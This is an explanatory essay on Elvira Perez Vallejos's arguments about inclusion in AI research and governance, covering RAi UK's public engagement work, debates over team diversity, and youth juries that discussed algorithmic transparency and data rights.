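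Oman also found a lot of "inclusion washing", in which researchers target a particular group to give the impression that it accepts a technology. She gives the example of a finding that black women support using AI to diagnose breast cancer. The researchers had approached only black women and had worded their questions in a way that encouraged this answer. A health service that relied on the finding could spend money on a system that black women don't want, while believing it had listened to them. Her criticism also applies to RAi UK, because holding an event for an excluded group is not enough if the organisers have already decided what they want to hear.

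The survey asked AI researchers about their own views, which matter to a project about the public because researchers often decide whether to consult anyone else. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. They wanted to know whether those voices, or the priorities of technology companies, were representative of researchers in general. They believe their survey is the largest of AI researchers so far.

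The fund did the most to give excluded people some control. It supported projects that underrepresented communities led or worked on, including one with the Workers' Observatory and another with the Migrants' Rights Network. Delivery riders who get jobs through an app already know what it is like to be managed by an algorithm, and a grant lets them choose what to research as well as answer other people's questions.

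The advisory panel had less power but more contact with the project's leaders. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, ran the panel. Its *Public Voices in AI* says it chose six members of varied locations and demographic backgrounds from people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI. This experience probably made their advice more useful, but it also meant that the panel brought few complete newcomers into the debate. The members met online six times, and in one early meeting they discussed which communities the proposed research would miss. Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025) also stresses the need to hear from the North of England, Northern Ireland and elsewhere, "not just London and the South East".

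The panel had some influence on the project. On its advice, the team presented the findings of the evidence review as a webtoon, a comic for reading on a phone, by a young working-class artist from Plymouth. The project also produced a database of evidence, a collection of examples, and a framework and workbook for organisations that want to involve the public. The framework distinguishes ways of taking part by how much power they give people. For example, a hospital could ask patients to comment on a chatbot it has already bought, or let them help decide whether to buy one. The second option takes more time and money, which the team acknowledges in the framework.

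Evidence that the panel influenced government is harder to find. In November 2024 it commented on early design ideas from civil servants who were setting up a new centre for digital government, but Connected by Data doesn't say what they did with the advice. In March 2025 the team launched its findings in Parliament. This gave politicians a chance to hear the findings, but it is not evidence that any of them changed a policy.

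Individual RAi UK projects provide better evidence of influence. PHAWM held workshops on health with 17 patients, teachers and parents, and others with 96 cultural heritage professionals. Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm" when checking an AI system, so that an audit would cover good outcomes as well as bad ones. At Northumbria University, Reem Talhouk's team ran a computer club in which young refugees and asylum seekers helped design lessons on AI and misinformation. The Guardian Foundation, a media education charity, has since shown interest in using the material in its schools programme, where it would reach children who have never met a refugee.

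## What does she argue about inclusion in AI and its governance?

Perez Vallejos argues that AI research needs women and other underrepresented people partly for what they know, and that recruiting them achieves little if the field keeps dismissing their subjects and methods. She makes this argument most fully in *Inclusivity and epistemology in AI*, a 2024 post on RAi UK's website that she signed with Kate Devlin and Caitlin Bentley. Epistemology is the theory of knowledge, and the post is mainly about how a field dominated by men decides what counts as knowledge.

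### From the Garrick Club to AI benchmarks

They start with the Garrick, an exclusive London club that admitted women in 2024 for the first time in nearly 200 years. They welcome the decision but wonder who would want to join a place that will probably keep its old culture "with a few women sprinkled in". They add that this is also a fair description of the technology sector.

The comparison is a little unfair to AI, since universities and technology companies don't openly bar women. But it makes the point that you can't tell whether anyone listens to the women in a department by counting them. The three think not being listened to explains why women in AI and data science leave technology jobs at a higher rate than men. They give no figures, and pay or long hours could also be reasons.

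The three add that people whom the field has excluded have skills and experience that could help to solve some of its hardest problems, so ignoring them makes AI worse as well as treating them badly. Colleagues can still ignore them after they are hired, by classing their work as "too social", "not technical" or "too subjective". The field then loses ideas from other disciplines, they argue, and some of its ability to criticise itself.

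They don't give an example, but one might be a government department that trains a system to detect benefit fraud using its inspectors' past decisions. If the inspectors have often mistaken irregular wages for undeclared income, the system will learn to make the same mistake. It will still score well on the benchmark (the standard test of its accuracy), because the benchmark consists of more decisions by the same inspectors. A researcher who interviewed innocent claimants might discover the problem in a week, but if her colleagues think interviews are too subjective to count as evidence, they will carry on improving the score.

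This is why the three say that equity in AI is "about so much more than datasets". It also depends on which benchmarks researchers use, what questions they ask of the data and whether they recognise the limits of their methods. In the fraud example, a bigger dataset of inspectors' decisions wouldn't help.

The three are impatient with further reports recommending more diversity, such as those from House of Lords committees and the European Commission. They see the lack of women in AI as a matter of social and economic justice, and argue that it keeps women from influencing strategic decisions and sharing power. They conclude that gender diversity and variety of method could be "two sides of the same coin", and that the field should value multidisciplinary work as highly as deeply technical work.

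### Women as leaders

Perez Vallejos makes a bolder claim in her own statement in RAi UK's 2023–24 annual report, where she celebrates the women who lead the Keystone Projects. She writes that women leaders in AI "champion gender-sensitive approaches and promote fairer data science", and that this leads to more inclusive AI. In the joint essay, the claim is only that women's leadership "can" influence how people design AI, and that better results may follow in time. The cautious version is easier to defend, because many women in AI work on subjects that have little to do with gender, such as making chips faster, and they shouldn't have to champion gender-sensitive approaches to deserve their jobs.

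In the same chapter of the annual report, the Equities Pillar insists that nobody should treat EDI and RRI as "tick boxes". This remark is outside her signed statement, so the wording may not be hers. It fits the essay well, since a headcount can easily be treated as a tick-box exercise.

### Would more diverse teams build fairer AI?

Diversity of people and diversity of disciplines address different problems, and a team can have one without the other. Five women with doctorates in machine learning might overlook the need for interviews in the fraud example. A team of five men that includes a sociologist and a welfare lawyer might think of interviews immediately but miss a problem with how the system treats maternity pay.

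The two kinds of diversity may still be linked in practice. Women are better represented in many social sciences than in computer science, so a field whose members look down on social research will probably put off more women than men. But a manager who wants both kinds has to recruit more widely as well as hire from other disciplines.

Stinson and Vlaad (2024) complain that people often present diversity as a solution to AI's ethical problems but seldom explain what they mean by it or how it would work. They think the usual notions of diversity are too weak to solve these problems, while advocates of stronger ones often appeal to moral principles that don't connect with what decision-makers in AI care about. Perez Vallejos, Devlin and Bentley partly avoid this criticism because they argue that exclusion damages AI itself. They are less clear about how newcomers' knowledge would influence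 a finished system.

One large experiment gives mixed evidence on whether diverse teams build fairer systems. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, had about 400 AI engineers each develop an algorithm to predict how well people would do at mathematics. They randomly varied conditions such as the quality of the training data and the engineers' incentives, then checked the predictions against the real performance of about 20,000 people. Biased training data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased algorithms. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved them.

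This counts against the idea that women individually write fairer code, but it supports having a mixture of people. It doesn't test the essay's main argument, because the engineers all worked on a problem someone else had chosen. Perez Vallejos and her colleagues care at least as much about who chooses the problem and the benchmark.

### Participation without power

People can also take part in a decision without affecting it. Sherry Arnstein argued this about American city planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks eight kinds of participation from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is only on the fourth rung because officials who ask for opinions can still ignore them.

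The essay offers a partial reply. The Garrick Club is an example of admitting people without giving them much influence, and the three explicitly want women to share power. They say less about how this would happen. The practices they credit with encouraging women to apply for the Keystone awards might help a researcher, but would do little for a benefit claimant whom an algorithm has flagged for suspected fraud. They also don't discuss what should happen when those in power want to keep it.

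That problem has probably become harder since they wrote. On a panel with Devlin in June 2025, the inclusion adviser Birgit Neu said that organisations had slashed their diversity budgets and staff while racing to get into AI. According to King's College London's *'As DEI is coming down, AI is going up'* (2025), Neu also warned that work on responsible AI often focuses on reducing bias, which isn't necessarily the same as actively including people.

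### The youth juries

In her own research, Perez Vallejos helped run two series of youth juries, which were more like focus groups than real juries. They give a more concrete idea of what inclusion in governance might involve.

The first series of youth juries was a collaboration with 5Rights, a children's digital rights group. Stephen Coleman of the University of Leeds led the report on the first nine juries, according to the university's *Young people call on government for greater digital rights*. The team launched the report at the House of Lords in January 2017, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights Conducts Youth Juries Across the UK*.

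Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of presentation methods for conducting youth juries*, describe the sessions, in which about twelve young people watched five short scenes with an actor playing the Internet. In one, a girl goes shopping with the Internet and discovers that the shops already know her shoe size and credit card number. When she asks how many people have this information, the Internet says around 56. After each scene the jurors discussed what should change, often in smaller groups, with a facilitator who tried not to lead them.

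Live actors are expensive, so the team showed later juries a video of the same scenes. In surveys before and after the sessions, it found no major differences between the two formats, so a school could run a jury without hiring a theatre company.

The second series was part of UnBias, a research project on bias in algorithms. In August 2024, Portillo, Dowthwaite and colleagues, including Perez Vallejos, published their analysis of the series in *A call to action*.

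| Series | Juries | Participants | What started the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5Rights, first wave | 9 | 107 | Scenes with live actors |
| 5Rights, second wave | 7 | 109 | Videos of the same scenes |
| UnBias, first wave | 14 | 144 | Slides and an imaginary legal case |
| UnBias, second wave | 11 | 116 | Stickers, data cards and a "black box" |

(An earlier report for participants, UnBias' *Youth Juries* (2018), counts 13 juries in the last wave instead of 11.)

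An UnBias jury lasted two hours. The guide for organisers allows 50 minutes for how websites use algorithms, 20 for regulation and 30 for transparency, plus an introduction and a break. In the first wave, participants acted as jurors in a case about an algorithm that had harmed someone. Volunteers from that wave formed an advisory group and helped to design the activities for the second. UnBias also used a physical black box, with a slot for data and no way to see what happened inside.

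The jurors had mixed feelings about algorithms. While 49% wanted their internet use to be more personalised, 45% agreed that websites shouldn't influence which information people get. To explore their views on transparency, the researchers showed them a flowchart, some computer code and the equation Facebook had used to explain its news feed. Opinions on the flowchart varied, but the jurors showed little enthusiasm for code. "Don't release the code, release what the code does," said one. The jurors wanted to know why an algorithm had recommended something, which of their data it had used and who else would get that data.

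This illustrates the essay's point about methods. Using the sort of method that some engineers would call "too social", the juries found that most teenagers would learn nothing from published code, even though an engineer might reasonably think that publishing it is the most transparent thing a company can do.

In *We asked young people what they want from the Internet*, Perez Vallejos and Koene (2017) report that the 5Rights jurors wanted the same moral standards online as offline. The jurors also suggested a time limit on storing personal data and an award or ranking for services that protect privacy. Perez Vallejos and Koene used these results to argue that young people should have a say in designing the web, in a debate that "expert" adults and their fears usually dominate.

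The first UnBias results were similar. Jurors wanted more knowledge, transparency, options and control, according to Perez Vallejos, Koene and colleagues (2017), in *Young people's policy recommendations on algorithm fairness*. The final analysis groups the demands into three:

- companies should explain their algorithms and use of data in an accessible way
- users should have more control over their data and what they see
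- governments should enforce transparency and make sure that people learn about these subjects

Perez Vallejos, Dowthwaite and colleagues (2021) argued in *The impact of algorithmic decision-making processes on young people's well-being* that governments should require designers to build in safeguards for users' well-being. In the 2024 paper, she and her co-authors called for a multidisciplinary regulator to oversee transparency. These are her clearest positions on governance, although she shares each with seven co-authors. They concern online services in general, including the recommendation systems that teenagers use every day.

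Portillo and colleagues acknowledge that the young people demand much the same things as older users. This counts slightly against the view that excluded groups bring distinctive knowledge. The finding is still useful because people often assume that teenagers who grew up with the internet don't care what companies do with their data.

The team submitted evidence from the juries to a parliamentary inquiry in 2018 and to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, while it was drafting a code on children's data. The code came into force in 2021 and requires online services to give children clear information, collect as little data as possible and protect privacy by default. It matches the jurors' demands well, but this doesn't show that their evidence influenced it, since children's charities were asking for similar things.

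Most jurors reached the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. The advisory group reached a higher rung because its members helped decide how the research worked, but nobody had any power over a platform or a regulator. The jurors knew this, and many told UnBias that they felt powerless, for example because they couldn't use a website without accepting its terms and conditions. The team recruited through schools in the Midlands, so the UnBias results may not represent teenagers elsewhere.

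### Positions that belong to RAi UK

Perez Vallejos's essay and her annual report statement are about who takes part in AI, and discuss neither particular AI laws nor catastrophic risk. Other researchers at RAi UK have taken positions on who should have a say in governing AI, but her role there doesn't show that she holds the same positions. For example, Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025) wrote to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on behalf of one of the Keystone Projects in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*, which she did not co-author.

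She also did not sign *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024), a response by 25 people to the United Nations' interim report on governing AI. The signatories complain that industry and large technology companies have dominated consultation and sidelined minority groups. They want practical ways to correct this, and more binding law with less self-regulation. They also note that understanding a system doesn't always let people opt out of it, as with facial recognition in a public place, which is a reason for caution about the youth juries' emphasis on transparency. The signatories' own consultation was fairly narrow. They invited RAi UK's partners to contribute and got 13 survey responses and 20 people on a video call, mostly academics.

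Responsible AI UK's *Responsible AI to Enable Flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025) puts more emphasis on local control. It summarises what workshop participants said, so it isn't evidence of Perez Vallejos's own views. They observed that AI from one country often works badly in another. Indonesia alone has more than 600 ethnic groups and 700 languages. They wanted local people to define what local involvement means, but recognised that this is difficult because grassroots organisations have to work within centuries-old hierarchies. A project that reaches a village through its leaders may miss the people those leaders exclude.

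The participants also said that policymakers need "more robust evidence" of what inclusive approaches achieve. Perez Vallejos, Devlin and Bentley think that the evidence has reached saturation point, but the reports that exasperate them mostly repeat that AI has too few women, which few people dispute. It is much harder to show that including more people leads to better AI or better laws, and a sceptical minister would want to see that before funding inclusive approaches.
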